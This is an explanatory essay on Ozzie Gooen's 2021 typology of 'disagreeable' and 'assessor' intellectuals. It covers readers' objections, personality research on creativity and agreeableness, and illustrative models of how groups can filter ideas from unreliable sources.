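# Disagreeables and Assessors: Ozzie Gooen's Two Types of Intellectual

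## What Gooen's post says

In a short essay of 5 November 2021, *Disagreeables and Assessors*, Ozzie Gooen, a programmer and researcher who builds tools for forecasting and estimation, described two types of intellectual. He describes disagreeables as combative, original, overconfident and often wrong, while assessors are careful and seldom wrong but propose few new ideas. Gooen (2021) offered the pair as a rough guess and hoped that somebody would test it.

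Gooen posted the essay on the EA Forum and LessWrong, the discussion sites of the overlapping effective altruism and rationalist movements. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, describes effective altruism as both a research field that looks for the best ways to do good and a practical movement that acts on the findings. The rationalist community grew up around blogs, chiefly LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten. Its members use probability theory and the psychology of bias to form more accurate beliefs and pursue their goals more effectively.

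Gooen has worked among both groups. He founded Guesstimate, a spreadsheet for estimates expressed as ranges instead of single numbers, and joined the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2017. In 2019 he started QURI, the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which built forecasting and estimation software for researchers. After about seven years, he announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that he was leaving for a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind and would remain president of QURI's board. The 2021 essay is about thinkers in general and does not discuss AI safety.

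### The two types

The table condenses the summary that Gooen gave at the end of his essay.

| | Disagreeables | Assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Innovation | Not being wrong |
| Traits | Inventive, individualistic, unreasonable, sometimes angry | Calibrated, nuanced, reasonable, calm |
| Typical statement | "There's a big conspiracy that everyone is in on" | A certain paper probably won't replicate, judging by the related papers |
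| Good for | New ideas, exposing huge mistakes, justified simplifications, hard problems in stigmatised areas | Setting priorities, filtering the disagreeables' ideas, catching many moderate mistakes |
| Failure modes | Wild overconfidence; persuading the public that a pet theory is accepted or self-evident | Too quiet to attract attention; accuracy about things that matter little |
| Examples | Socrates, Nietzsche, the essayist Nassim Taleb, the economist Robin Hanson, the early Steve Jobs | Bertrand Russell, the biographer Robert Caro, the blogger Scott Alexander, superforecasters, Eisenhower |

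The noun "disagreeable" comes from personality psychology, where agreeableness is one of the "Big Five" broad traits, along with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* links agreeableness to altruism and cooperation, motivated by a wish for harmony between people. *The Effects of Partner Extraversion and Agreeableness on Trust* describes agreeable people as warm, helpful and more likely to mediate conflicts in teams. People who score low on the trait mind conflict less. The definition doesn't cover having ideas or being wrong about them. Gooen linked low agreeableness to originality, overconfidence and frequent error, and each link is a separate factual claim that could be false even if the others are true.

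The frequent errors Gooen describes are mostly false positives, meaning wrong ideas that someone puts forward or accepts as good. He compares disagreeables to "idea detectors" with the sensitivity turned up past the maximum. Similarly, a more sensitive smoke alarm misses fewer fires but goes off more often over burnt toast. If the comparison holds, a disagreeable who set a stricter threshold to make fewer mistakes would also reject some good ideas. The comparison leaves out part of Gooen's description, because a detector only finds things that already exist, and he also credits disagreeables with coming up with ideas.

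Assessors are well calibrated, which means that their stated confidence matches their results. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* tested calibration by checking whether about 20% of the forecasts made at a probability of 0.20 came true, about 30% of those made at 0.30, and so on. A well-calibrated person is not necessarily worth consulting. Someone who answers "fifty-fifty" before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but gives no useful information. Gooen also requires that an assessor's assertions be very likely to be true. An assessor therefore needs enough discernment to separate true claims from false ones and justify high confidence about some of them.

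Superforecasters are probably his clearest case, since their accuracy has been scored. They are the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, the best known of which ran from 2011 to 2015. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes how those tournaments worked. The research wing of the US intelligence community funded five university groups to predict hundreds of outcomes, including the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea, and the most accurate group won. Accuracy was measured by the Brier score, which is the sum of the squared gaps between each probability and its outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and squaring the gaps penalizes confident misses heavily. A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 to the score if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not.

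One of the five groups, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers worldwide and called the best of them "superforecasters". The project's forecasters as a whole reached exceptionally high calibration. According to *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, the project attributed this to how it designed its teams and incentives, and it had evidence that training helped too. That complicates the idea of an assessor as a kind of person, because some of what Gooen admires in assessors seems to depend on practice and on the setting they work in.

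### Which mistakes each type catches

Gooen illustrates the division of labour with the story of the emperor's new clothes. If the emperor is naked, a disagreeable will be the first to say so, and loudly. But if the emperor has a large set of broadly reasonable policies and a few are subtly mistaken, shouting doesn't help. An assessor has to go through the policies one by one, find the faulty ones and explain what is wrong with them.

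The two errors differ in size and in what keeps people from correcting them. Everyone at the parade can see that the emperor is naked, but no one is willing to break with the crowd. With the policies, nobody minds hearing about the mistake, but finding it takes patience. Each type is therefore weak where the other is strong. According to Gooen, assessors don't put much effort into questioning a group's most deeply held assumptions, so a group of only assessors could be right about many details within a wrong framework. Disagreeables sometimes say a group is wrong when it is right.

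In the essay's second example, the disagreeable calls an organisation a huge Ponzi scheme, and the assessor answers that there is some truth in this, "but it's a big oversimplification". The assessor serves the listener better if the organisation merely oversells itself, but if it is a fraud, the assessor has softened a warning that mattered. Gooen claims that the assessor will be right more often, although the disagreeable could still be right when the most is at stake.

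### How the types see each other

Both types are frustrated with mainstream epistemics, the ordinary ways a society forms and checks its beliefs, but for different reasons. Disagreeables value boldness and novelty, and they see assessors as "boring blankfaces and bureaucrats" who keep a suffocating status quo in place. Assessors, who value getting things right even when the truth is tedious, see disagreeables as reckless cult leaders who spread confusion.

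Gooen himself gives some grounds for the second charge. He observes that disagreeables often work either alone or at the top of an organisation whose members believe nearly everything they say. In either position, they get little correction. But he also agreed, in reply to a reader, that assessors can easily team up against disagreeables, particularly when they don't respect them, and gave the example of a company that fills up with MBAs.

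Gooen also had the feeling that rationalists lean disagreeable and effective altruists lean towards assessment, but he gave no evidence for this. Both movements describe their aims much as he describes those of assessors. Effective altruists list a "scout mindset" among their principles, which *Effective altruism in depth* describes as seeking the most accurate picture of the world and staying ready to change one's mind. LessWrong's welcome page gives the aim of being "less wrong about the world than the day before", which is very nearly the goal that Gooen's table assigns to assessors. His impression may still be correct, since a community's stated aims are weak evidence of how its members behave. His own examples don't settle the question, because Hanson, whom he lists as a disagreeable, and Alexander, whom he lists as an assessor, are both prominent among rationalist readers.

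### What he recommends

Gooen thinks that ideally disagreeables would come up with ideas and assessors would assess them, but he says this is really hard to do. Disagreeables don't introduce themselves as such. They tend to have compelling arguments for why everyone else, including assessors, is wrong, and they sincerely believe their own mistakes, so listeners won't find signs of bad faith. Assessors are easy to overlook, because an excellent one who is still unsure after long research can sound just like an ordinary person who is unsure.

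Until somebody arranges the combination, Gooen can rarely recommend an interesting book outright. He recommends such books only to people who already know the topic and the surrounding debate, and warns that they might do other readers more harm than good. He is similarly cautious about people whose ideas excite him, and advises waiting for others to review those ideas before taking them too seriously, though the wait will probably be long.

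The rule makes sense given the failure he lists for disagreeables, which is convincing the public that a pet theory is widely accepted or self-evident. A reader who knows the debate can do the assessor's work alone, noticing where the author has skipped an objection or presented a minority opinion as settled. A newcomer can't, and may end up equally confident in the good idea and the bad ones. But the rule also keeps bold books from the people who would find them most novel, and it helps only those with an adviser who can tell which books need the warning.

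### Limits and reception

Gooen hedged the scheme heavily, mostly outside the main text. In an opening note, he called it a rough guess, said he had cut qualifying phrases for clarity, and asked readers not to take it too literally. He was unsure about some of his examples, including David Hume, whom he had classed as an assessor based on several summaries. He also did not think the list of types was complete, and mentioned "bulldogs", who champion one or two ideas dogmatically for decades, as another.

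In replies to readers, Gooen wrote that the grouping rested on anecdotal data and that he would not be too surprised if it were wrong. He wanted a cluster analysis, a statistical method that would use measurements of many intellectuals to show whether they fall into separate groups. He expected the two types to cover only a minority of intellectuals. He preferred that people use his terms to find something better, perhaps a "Big 5 of Intellectuals", and did not particularly want the terms themselves to catch on.

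Two of his other concessions are in tension. He described the types as a spectrum, but he also thought that one person can have the strengths of both. Nobody could be at both ends of a single spectrum. If some people are highly original and also seldom wrong, then originality and accuracy are two separate scales, and each type is high on one and lower on the other. The difference affects his advice, because a group would need different people for the two jobs if there were a single spectrum, but with two scales it could also look for the rare person who does both, or train people to do both.

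The essay collected 91 points on the EA Forum. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, called it one of the rare posts that clearly expressed something he found intuitively true but had never properly thought about. Such recognition is only weak evidence that the description is accurate, because popular personality tests produce it too. Gooen himself had noted that his scheme somewhat resembled the Myers–Briggs test, and a reader replied that it is hard to tell from the outside which such models have predictive power and which are merely entertaining.

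Other readers had trouble sorting people into the two types. The first person AbigailT tried to place had strong traits of both. The economist Bryan Caplan seemed to fit neither neatly, because he is disagreeable without being angry and tries hard not to be wrong while cheerfully telling others why they are. Gooen answered that Caplan leans disagreeable, though less intensely than others, and that his books are deliberately edgy while his interviews are often more reasonable. Gooen had also split Steve Jobs between the types, listing the early Jobs as a disagreeable and part of the late Jobs as an assessor. He remarked that chief executives can give the public a wildly inaccurate picture of themselves while making good decisions inside the company. A reader with a background in science raised the most substantial objection, that plenty of original thinkers are perfectly agreeable.

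One LessWrong reader avoided the problem of sorting people by treating the types as roles to take up in a discussion rather than as descriptions of people. That fits what Gooen wrote about himself. He thought he was not a great example of either type but could lean one way or the other depending on the situation, and he knew he was probably overconfident about his own research projects while working on them.

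Another reader there asked whether disagreeables are really "excellent" at coming up with ideas, given that a stopped clock is also right twice a day. Gooen replied that he had meant only the good disagreeables, the interesting ones worth paying attention to. His examples cannot show how often a combative, overconfident person is original, because he had already left out the unoriginal ones.

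## Whether original thinkers are disagreeable and overconfident

Gooen's label "disagreeable" covers originality, combativeness and overconfidence, but a person can have one of these traits without the others. Many combative people have nothing new to say, and someone with many new ideas may be pleasant and know that most of them will fail.

### Generators who get along with people

Will Bradshaw, a reader, objected that plenty of original thinkers are agreeable, but he accepted in his reply to Gooen that people who generate ideas are often overconfident and poorly calibrated. He could also see how a bad temper might help, since impatience with other people's failings can push someone to make something better. But in science he had met a different sort of generator, who was very intelligent and excitable, and had many ideas and was impatient to try them. He thought such a person would probably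 be overconfident too, but would feel no particular urge to yell about other people's bad ideas.

Stefan Schubert had made a similar distinction a few years earlier, in a LessWrong post that he never finished. He called people who produce ideas "generators" and people who judge them "evaluators", and did not assume that generators are disagreeable. Bradshaw considered this version safer than Gooen's, which is almost necessarily true because it makes one fewer claim. Gooen acknowledged that it was quite possibly better than his own.

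He still kept his impression. He had noticed a distinct cluster of disagreeable generators and struggled to think of agreeable ones, apart from the futurist Anders Sandberg and perhaps some other futurists and religious people. He suspected that few of the top intellectuals he respects would score at or above the 70th percentile for agreeableness. By definition, about 30% of the population scores that high, so his hunch is informative only if the share among top intellectuals is well below 30%. Even then, it might not separate his two types, because top intellectuals include assessors. If assessors also score low, then low agreeableness would be a trait of intellectuals in general and wouldn't be evidence of originality.

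Other readers offered counterexamples. Simon Grimm named the entrepreneur Spencer Greenberg, who once put his own agreeableness at the 77th percentile. Evan Murphy suggested Einstein, though he admitted he hadn't read a biography of him, and Michael Greger, the physician behind NutritionFacts.org. A few counterexamples can't refute a claim that something is rare. But Greger readily points out flaws in other people's studies in a silly, enthusiastic way, which shows that someone can disagree with people all the time without being disagreeable. An observer who goes by published opinions could easily mistake one for the other.

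Bradshaw also guessed, in what he called wild speculation, that the link varies by field. In a field where much is still unexplored, a newcomer can do a lot of work before contradicting anybody. But in a field where people mostly propose new theories about well-studied things, a new idea is useful only if some of the earlier work is wrong, and the people who did that work will probably want to fight. Generators in such a field would be disproportionately disagreeable because the more agreeable ones had given up or gone elsewhere. On this account, a taste for conflict helps people keep going when their ideas are attacked, but has little to do with how they come up with them.

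### Having an idea and getting it used

Hunter and Cushenbery (2015), in *Is Being a Jerk Necessary for Originality?*, looked at those two stages separately, in two laboratory experiments with students.

In the first, 201 students filled in personality questionnaires and listed unusual uses for everyday objects, a basic test of idea generation. Each then spent ten minutes alone typing ideas for marketing their university's online campus. They then formed groups of three and had 20 minutes to write a joint plan. Disagreeable students did no better than agreeable ones at thinking up marketing ideas or unusual uses, but their groups adopted more of their ideas. Jarrett (2015), in *People low in agreeableness are particularly adept at selling their creative ideas*, adds that this advantage was larger in groups with more disagreeable members.

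With a sample of 201, even if the measured correlation had been exactly zero, the true one could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.14 and 0.14. The experiment is therefore evidence against a strong link between disagreeableness and originality, at least among students, but it doesn't rule out a weak one.

In the second experiment, Hunter and Cushenbery put 291 students in an online chat with two supposed fellow students, who were really the researchers' assistants. The participants first shared ideas for a gift, and the assistants responded from a script that was either supportive or critical. *A Disagreeable Personality Can Help Get Original Ideas Noticed*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, quotes one critical response, "that was a really boring idea." Everyone then proposed ideas for the dorm room of the future, with the assistants offering competing suggestions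 that were either creative or dull.

Disagreeable students shared more original ideas than agreeable ones only when the group was critical and the other members' ideas were original. When the other members were supportive and creative, disagreeable students proposed less original ideas than agreeable ones. Cushenbery told Fortune in *The pros and cons of being the office jerk* (2015) that people in supportive groups saw the pushy members as "going too far".

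This exception concerns the ideas students shared, which may differ from the ideas they had. A student who has just heard that her last idea was boring may think of something equally original but type something safer. If so, the result fits Bradshaw's guess fairly well, since disagreeableness helped where new ideas met resistance. But his guess doesn't explain why the other members' ideas had to be original too.

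The first experiment also suggests why Gooen might see a cluster that isn't there. The intellectuals he had in mind were people whose ideas had already reached him. If disagreeable people are better at getting their ideas adopted, they will be overrepresented among well-known original thinkers even if they are no more original than anyone else, and he will not think of the agreeable generators whose proposals were not adopted.

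It is unclear how far these findings apply to Nietzsche or Robin Hanson. The participants were students working on short tasks involving marketing plans and dorm furniture. A group with 20 minutes to produce a plan has little time to tire of a pushy member, and Jarrett points out that the benefits of being pushy might not last over weeks, months or years of working together.

### Creative scientists and creative employees

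Research on eminent and creative people better supports Gooen's view. Feist's *A Meta-Analysis of Personality in Scientific and Artistic Creativity* (1998) pooled studies that compared scientists with non-scientists, more creative scientists with less creative ones, and artists with non-artists. Creative people were more open to new experiences, less conventional, and more self-confident, dominant, hostile and impulsive. Hostility was among the largest differences. A review by Roberts, Feist and colleagues, *Finding and Developing the 21st Century Scientific Pioneer* (2024), also lists low agreeableness among the traits of creative scientists, along with openness, dominance, ambition and intelligence. Most of those scientists worked in the 20th century, and the review recommends repeating the tests on people other than older white men.

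Feist's detailed results are more mixed. Matuschak's *Exceptional ability may correlate with personality traits* lists the gaps Feist found between more and less creative scientists on the California Psychological Inventory, a personality questionnaire. The more creative scientists scored 0.53 standard deviations higher on dominance, but also 0.77 higher on tolerance. According to *The Language of Creativity*, a later paper on how creative scientists and artists write, agreeableness had one of the smallest effects in Feist's analysis. That is hard to reconcile with Feist's own summary, which emphasizes hostility. Perhaps the creative groups were more hostile without being colder or less cooperative in other ways, but this is a guess.

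The writer Gwern collected more of this research in a LessWrong post, *The Personality of (great/creative) Scientists*. In one study that he quotes, Feist and Frank Barron followed a group of students for 44 years, and the more tolerant ones achieved more creatively over their lifetimes, even after allowing for intellect and early promise. In another, Ravenna Helson compared creative female mathematicians with less creative ones of similar IQ. Observers who did not know which were which rated the creative women as more "rebellious and non-conforming". In a third study, of 196 academic psychologists, those who enjoyed competing with others published more but received fewer citations.

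Gooen's table lists "individualistic" and "disagreeable" together among the traits of his first type, but the evidence that original thinkers are individualistic is better than the evidence that they are disagreeable. A person can be both rebellious and tolerant. A mathematician, for example, can ignore the conventions of her field and still be tolerant of the people in it.

Among ordinary employees and students, the link with low agreeableness mostly disappears or even reverses. Zhu et al. combined 91 papers with a total of 32,786 participants and found that agreeable people showed more innovation behaviour. But innovation behaviour includes carrying out ideas as well as having them, and agreeable people may get more help with carrying them out. In *Personal correlates of creative performance*, a January 2026 review of 82 studies of workers, Cebrián and Ramos-Villagrasa report a correlation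 of 0.46 between openness and creative performance, but they don't single out agreeableness as a main correlate. In 44 of those studies, supervisors rated employees' creativity, and they may well undervalue the ideas of people who argue.

In *Cantankerous creativity*, Silvia, Kaufman and colleagues tried to separate bad temper from arrogance. They used HEXACO, a six-trait model of personality that distinguishes honesty–humility (roughly, being sincere and unpretentious) from agreeableness. Among 1,304 participants, agreeableness had no relationship with creativity, while people low in honesty–humility scored as more creative. This may mean that Gooen should have written about arrogant people instead of disagreeable ones. However, the participants were undergraduates who reported on their own creativity, as Pacific Standard's *The Focused Arrogance of the Highly Creative* notes, so arrogant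 people could have scored high just by thinking well of themselves.

Openness predicts creativity much more reliably than low agreeableness does, in both scientists and employees, so someone looking for original thinkers would do better to look for curiosity than for rudeness. Bradshaw's picture of the scientist who finds everything cool also has some support. A survey of scientists, *Individual differences in scientists' aesthetic disposition, aesthetic experiences, and aesthetic sensitivity*, found that agreeable scientists had aesthetic experiences in their work more often, and the association was as strong as the one for openness. But the survey didn't measure how original their work was.

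### Confidence and overconfidence

Bradshaw and Gooen agreed that generators tend to be overconfident, and perhaps for that reason neither argued for it. In personality research, Feist found that creative people were more self-confident, and Cebrián and Ramos-Villagrasa found a correlation of 0.45 between creative performance and creative self-efficacy, which is a person's belief in their own ability to be creative. Neither result shows overconfidence, because original people who believe they are original may be right. To show overconfidence, a researcher would have to test how well calibrated original people are about their own ideas.

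A long list of failures wouldn't show overconfidence either. If a scientist proposes ten ideas, gives each a one-in-ten chance, and one works, she is perfectly calibrated even though nine of her ideas failed.

One reader, konrad, nevertheless argued that overconfidence seems "basically required to keep going" unless the people around a disagreeable treat failure as useful. A scientist who realistically gives her idea a 10% chance may not spend five years on it, while a colleague who wrongly gives the same idea 80% will. Gooen's overconfidence about his own research projects fits this argument. He didn't think it worth correcting, because he was going to carry on with a project for a while regardless. If konrad is right, overconfidence is common among people who stick with unlikely ideas and should be less common among people who merely have them.

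### Why outspoken people are wrong more often

Schubert also pointed Gooen to an essay by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, *Why assholes are more likely to be wrong*. Mercier offers an explanation of the disagreeables' errors that doesn't assume any flaw in their thinking.

Mercier starts with a person who holds an opinion and expects others to reject it. Whether the person speaks up depends on confidence and agreeableness. People who are sure of an opinion see less risk of looking foolish, and because confidence goes with accuracy in at least some settings, the opinions people voice tend to be the better ones. People who want to get along with everyone are less willing to challenge a consensus. Mercier assumes that disagreeable people's private thoughts are as accurate as anyone else's ("they're assholes, not idiots"). But they need less confidence before they speak, so they voice more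 of their weak ideas. The controversial opinions they voice are therefore more likely to be wrong than those voiced by agreeable people.

This is Berkson's paradox, in which two unrelated qualities become negatively correlated when we look only at cases selected for a combination of the two. For example, if a restaurant can survive on either good food or a good location, the surviving restaurants with the best locations will tend to have worse food, even if food and location were unrelated when the restaurants opened.

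An example with invented numbers illustrates Mercier's argument. Two people each have 100 controversial thoughts. Each holds 50 firmly, of which 80% are right, and 50 weakly, of which 30% are right. The agreeable person voices only the firmly held thoughts, while the disagreeable person voices all 100.

| Speaker | Thoughts voiced | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 50 firm | 40 | 10 | 80% |
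| Disagreeable | 50 firm and 50 weak | 55 | 45 | 55% |

The two are equally good thinkers, with 55 correct thoughts each, but the disagreeable one has shared 15 more good ideas and 35 more bad ones. An audience would probably describe this person much as Gooen describes his disagreeables, as a source of new ideas who is often wrong. A lower bar for speaking is enough to produce both the new ideas and the errors. The agreeable person's higher bar also means that 15 good ideas go unheard.

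The effect depends on people being right more often when they are more confident. If the firm and the weak thoughts were each right 55% of the time, both speakers would be right 55% of the time, and the disagreeable one would just talk more. The effect also depends on agreeable people keeping quiet. Mercier cites studies in which they conformed more, and the results from Hunter and Cushenbery's critical chat groups are consistent with that. *Voice, Creativity, and Big Five Personality Traits* (Zare and Flinchbaugh, 2019), a meta-analysis of speaking up at work, gives less support. It lists openness, extraversion and conscientiousness as good predictors, but not agreeableness. But many suggestions at work offend nobody, and Mercier's argument covers only those that might. In a group that welcomes odd ideas, the agreeable person has less reason to hold back, so the gap between the two speakers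 should shrink.

Hal Morris, a commenter on the essay, wondered whether the idea is circular, since we may call people assholes precisely because they confidently say a lot of wrong things. A questionnaire that measures agreeableness separately from accuracy would avoid this problem, but Gooen had only casual impressions of public intellectuals.

Mercier and Gooen disagree about what the disagreeable person believes. Mercier's disagreeable person voices weak hunches and could say that they are weak. If this person gave 80% confidence to the firm thoughts and 30% to the others, the calibration would be perfect, even with 45 errors out of 100. Gooen's disagreeables "really truly and absolutely believe their inaccuracies". Such a person might hold all 100 thoughts with 80% confidence, and so expect 80 to be right when only 55 are. Asking "how sure are you?" separates most of the good ideas from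 the bad with Mercier's speaker, but not with Gooen's, who gives the same answer every time. The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside, because many people state a hunch as flatly as a conviction.

A cluster analysis like the one Gooen asked for could help if it included each person's agreeableness, originality, stated confidence and later results. Nobody appears to have published one.

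## How a group can use unreliable sources of ideas

A group deciding whether to listen to people who are often wrong needs to know how many good ideas it would otherwise miss, and how much work it takes to find them among the bad ones. It can make this decision without knowing whether original people are unusually disagreeable.

### What a checker adds

Suppose a field has 1,000 candidate ideas, and 10 of them are good. Two people read them all and form a rough impression of how promising each one is. Their impressions of good and bad ideas follow two bell curves of the same width. The average good idea seems one standard deviation more promising than the average bad one, so the curves overlap a lot. Both people are equally discerning and differ only in how promising an idea must seem before they put it forward, like the two speakers in Mercier's argument.

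The cautious person sets the bar two standard deviations above the average bad idea, so about 16% of the good ideas and 2.3% of the bad ones clear it. The bold person sets it level with the average bad idea, so 84% of the good ideas and half of the bad ones clear it. A checker then examines each proposal using fresh evidence and passes 90% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. The last two rows give the results with a weaker checker, who passes 20% of the bad ones.

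| List | Good ideas | Bad ideas | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, unchecked | 1.6 | 22.5 | 7% |
| Bold, unchecked | 8.4 | 495 | 2% |
| Cautious, checked | 1.4 | 1.1 | 56% |
| Bold, checked | 7.6 | 25 | 23% |
| Cautious, weaker checker | 1.4 | 4.5 | 24% |
| Bold, weaker checker | 7.6 | 99 | 7% |

Anyone who had to act on an unchecked list would probably prefer the cautious one. But after the good checker filters it, the bold list has about as many bad ideas as the unchecked cautious list and almost five times as many good ones.

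Checking the longer list takes about 500 checks, compared with 24 for the cautious list. Each extra good idea takes about 78 more checks and lets through about four more bad ideas, or about 15 with the weaker checker. A drug company might gladly accept this if one working drug covers the cost of many failed trials. A hospital choosing which treatments to give its patients tomorrow should not, because each bad idea that gets through harms someone.

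A second check would take much less work than the first, because only about 32 ideas are left after the good checker's review. Another equally good check, again with new evidence, would leave 6.8 good ideas and 1.2 bad ones. A group can therefore start with a quick check that rejects most of the bad ideas and save its slow, laborious checks for the few that survive.

This works only if the checker has fresh evidence. A checker who had only the bold person's impressions could only raise the bar again, and would end up with the cautious person's list. Similarly, a reviewer who finds a theory convincing for the same reasons as its author adds little check on it.

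### Judging thinkers by their best idea

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019) that a source of important new ideas is usually worth using even if many of its ideas are wrong. He imagines a box that produces a scientific hypothesis at the press of a button. Half of its hypotheses are false, and the other half are as important as relativity. The box would quickly become the most valuable object in the world. Alexander guesses that this would still be true if only 1% of its hypotheses were right, and even 0.1% seems pretty good to him.

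When so few hypotheses are true, though, the tests have to be very accurate. If one in 1,000 is true, a checker who approves 5% of the false ones will approve at least about 50 of them for every true one.

Alexander thinks geniuses are like the box. Isaac Newton discovered the law of gravitation and also spent years looking for codes in the Bible. Alexander suggests that both came from an unusual sensitivity to patterns, which sometimes leads people to see patterns that aren't there. This resembles Gooen's idea detector with its sensitivity set too high. A list of geniuses with terrible ideas can't show that genius and terrible ideas go together, because it leaves out people who had only good ideas, and Alexander says that Einstein had almost no such failures. But Alexander's advice works even without a common cause, because physicists could use Newton's gravity without wasting time on his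 Bible codes.

He therefore recommends positive selection, in which one good idea makes a thinker worth reading, over negative selection, in which one bad idea rules the thinker out. He took the terms from Alyssa Vance, who had applied them to choosing people for teams, colleges and jobs. In *Negative and Positive Selection*, Vance objects to negative selection because errors accumulate over a long series of tests. For example, an outstanding candidate with a 95% chance of passing each of 20 tests has only a 36% chance of passing them all.

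Commenters on Vance's post pointed out that negative selection suits some jobs. One argued that an insubordinate data-entry clerk does more harm than a genius at data entry does good. Another proposed, as a general rule, playing safe where an average result is good enough and risking failure where it isn't. Taking that risk makes more sense in reading than in hiring, because a reader can take one idea from a book and ignore the rest, while an employer has to take on the whole person.

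Alexander cautioned that people who want to learn the basics of a field should read a textbook, and that those who can't tell when an author is wrong should choose one who reliably gives the conventional view. He also accepted that if someone's first 99 ideas are stupid, the hundredth is more likely to have a hidden flaw, even if it seems good. In the table, likewise, an idea that has passed the good checker is right 56% of the time if it came from the cautious person, but only 23% if it came from the bold one. So a thinker's record still matters after someone has checked the idea, unless the check is close to perfect.

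### Whether ideas or checks are scarce

Alexander's case also rests on his view that coming up with an original idea is much harder than judging one. He thinks that if the astronomer Arthur Eddington had not tested general relativity during the 1919 eclipse, someone else would have. Gooen, by contrast, warned that anyone who wants a bold thinker's ideas reviewed will "likely be waiting a while". If Gooen is right, checking is scarcer than original ideas, and another bold thinker would mostly add to the ideas waiting for review.

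The two views are compatible, because judging an idea can be much easier than having one and still take up more of a group's time. At two ideas a week, the bold list in the example would take almost five years to check. Judging is also harder and less rewarded in some fields than in others. Relativity made a precise prediction that an astronomer could test, and whoever tested it could expect to become famous. Checking a provocative book about society can take a month without settling whether the book is right, and it rarely makes anyone famous. Alexander's advice seems best suited to fields with easy, decisive tests. In fields like those Gooen had in mind, a group may gain more from another good reviewer than from another source of ideas.

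### Why communities vet thinkers

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, used to make the same argument as Alexander. In a comment on *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*, she explained why she had come to regret it.

Her first reason was that a community needs vetting. Physicists, or people working on AI safety, can't re-examine every conclusion each time they want to build on it. So they treat some thinkers as in good standing, and accept a claim as established when nearly all of them agree on it. This only works if thinkers can lose that standing, and Salamon thought that ridiculing obviously bad reasoning helps a community decide who should. Alexander had acknowledged something similar when he wrote that "social engineers" should steer others away from authors who are wrong too often. Salamon found the term dismissive, since vetting contributes a lot to a group's ability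 to produce new knowledge.

Her second reason applies even to listeners who only want to collect hypotheses. A source who lies or manipulates can disrupt their thinking for a long time, and Salamon doubted that a person could catch every trick alone. A group does better if its members tell each other who has used dishonest tactics before. The 5% error rate in the example applies only if the bad ideas aren't designed to fool the checker, and a manipulative source will pick the ones most likely to do so.

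Salamon wanted to rule out dishonest thinkers, but not honest ones who are often wrong. She thought a single correct, important and new hypothesis was enough to qualify an honest thinker. In November 2020 she added that she would no longer write the comment the same way, though she left the original up.

Alexander mostly agreed. He had been thinking about books, and conceded that people's filters work less well in person, where charisma is more powerful. He also saw no way to give his advice only to people who can discard falsehoods, because gullible people don't know they are gullible. He still thought the essay was worth having, but wished he had included more warnings. Gooen's rule for recommending bold books wouldn't have helped him, because an essayist writing for strangers can't tell which readers already know the debate.

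### Separate places and separate scores

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed dividing up settings instead of people. In a LessWrong comment that a reader pointed out to Gooen, he argued that a healthy society has some places where people may say many false things, as long as they occasionally come up with something very valuable. He thought others shouldn't punish them for their false beliefs, but should put up signs around the place, such as "80% boring true beliefs 19% crap 1% gold". Stricter groups should watch the place and learn to pick out the gold, and policy decisions, for example about COVID, should rely on those groups.

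Garrabrant put most of the responsibility for catching errors on listeners. He argued that a society that relies on speakers to be careful is vulnerable to anyone who isn't, and that people who worry about every false statement will have fewer ideas. He asked his own listeners to keep two scores for him, one for whether he sometimes says false things and one for whether he sometimes has good ideas. If they could keep only one, he preferred the second, and he was willing to give up being trusted as a source of facts. Gooen wrote that he agreed "a lot" with separating new ideas from vetted ones.

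Listeners need the signs because they should trust an idea from the bold list less, even after it has been checked. But few people would volunteer to be labelled 19% crap, so people who have watched the speakers for some time will probably have to put the signs up. The signs also do little about Salamon's second worry, because a charismatic speaker can win people over even after a warning.

Garrabrant thought he was good at generating ideas partly because he does the same thing in his own head, where he quarantines his crazy ideas without squashing them. Rationalists call a similar process "babble and prune", after a series of posts by the LessWrong user alkjash. *Babble*, the first post, describes thinking as two steps. A person first uses a weak filter to produce many possibilities, such as words that would fit grammatically into a sentence, and then uses a strong filter to pick the best.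 A person whose strong filter is much better than their supply of possibilities has nothing to say. According to alkjash, this happens particularly to people who read much more than they write, because other people's published words have already been through a filter.

A commenter compared this to generative adversarial networks, a type of AI system in which one neural network produces images and another is trained to detect the fakes. If the second network catches every fake, the first gets no information about which of its attempts were better and stops improving. Similarly, if reviewers reject every proposal from a newcomer without saying which were nearly good enough, the newcomer has no way to learn.

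Garrabrant wrote as if rigour and new ideas conflict a great deal, but said he did not know how much they do. He thought a community might find more good ideas in the long run by getting better at rejecting bad ones. In the example of the 1,000 ideas, there is a conflict if the ability to tell good ideas from bad stays fixed, because putting forward more good ideas then means putting forward more bad ones too. Improving that ability reduces the conflict. If the average good idea seemed two standard deviations more promising than the average bad one, instead of one, the same 8.4 good ideas would come with 157 bad ones instead of 495.

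He also noticed that he wasn't afraid to call for more rigour but was afraid to call for less, in case he was wrong or people marked him as someone who says false things. If others feel the same way, a community will hear more arguments for rigour than it should.

### Models of divided scientific labour

Gooen assumes that a group gains from having different kinds of thinkers, and philosophers of science have modeled a similar idea. In the models of Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens, scientists choose projects by comparing how much they could contribute with how much reward they could expect. Under certain assumptions, they spread themselves well across projects even if all of them are selfish. But they all choose the same way, so these models explain why scientists work on different things without assuming different kinds of scientist.

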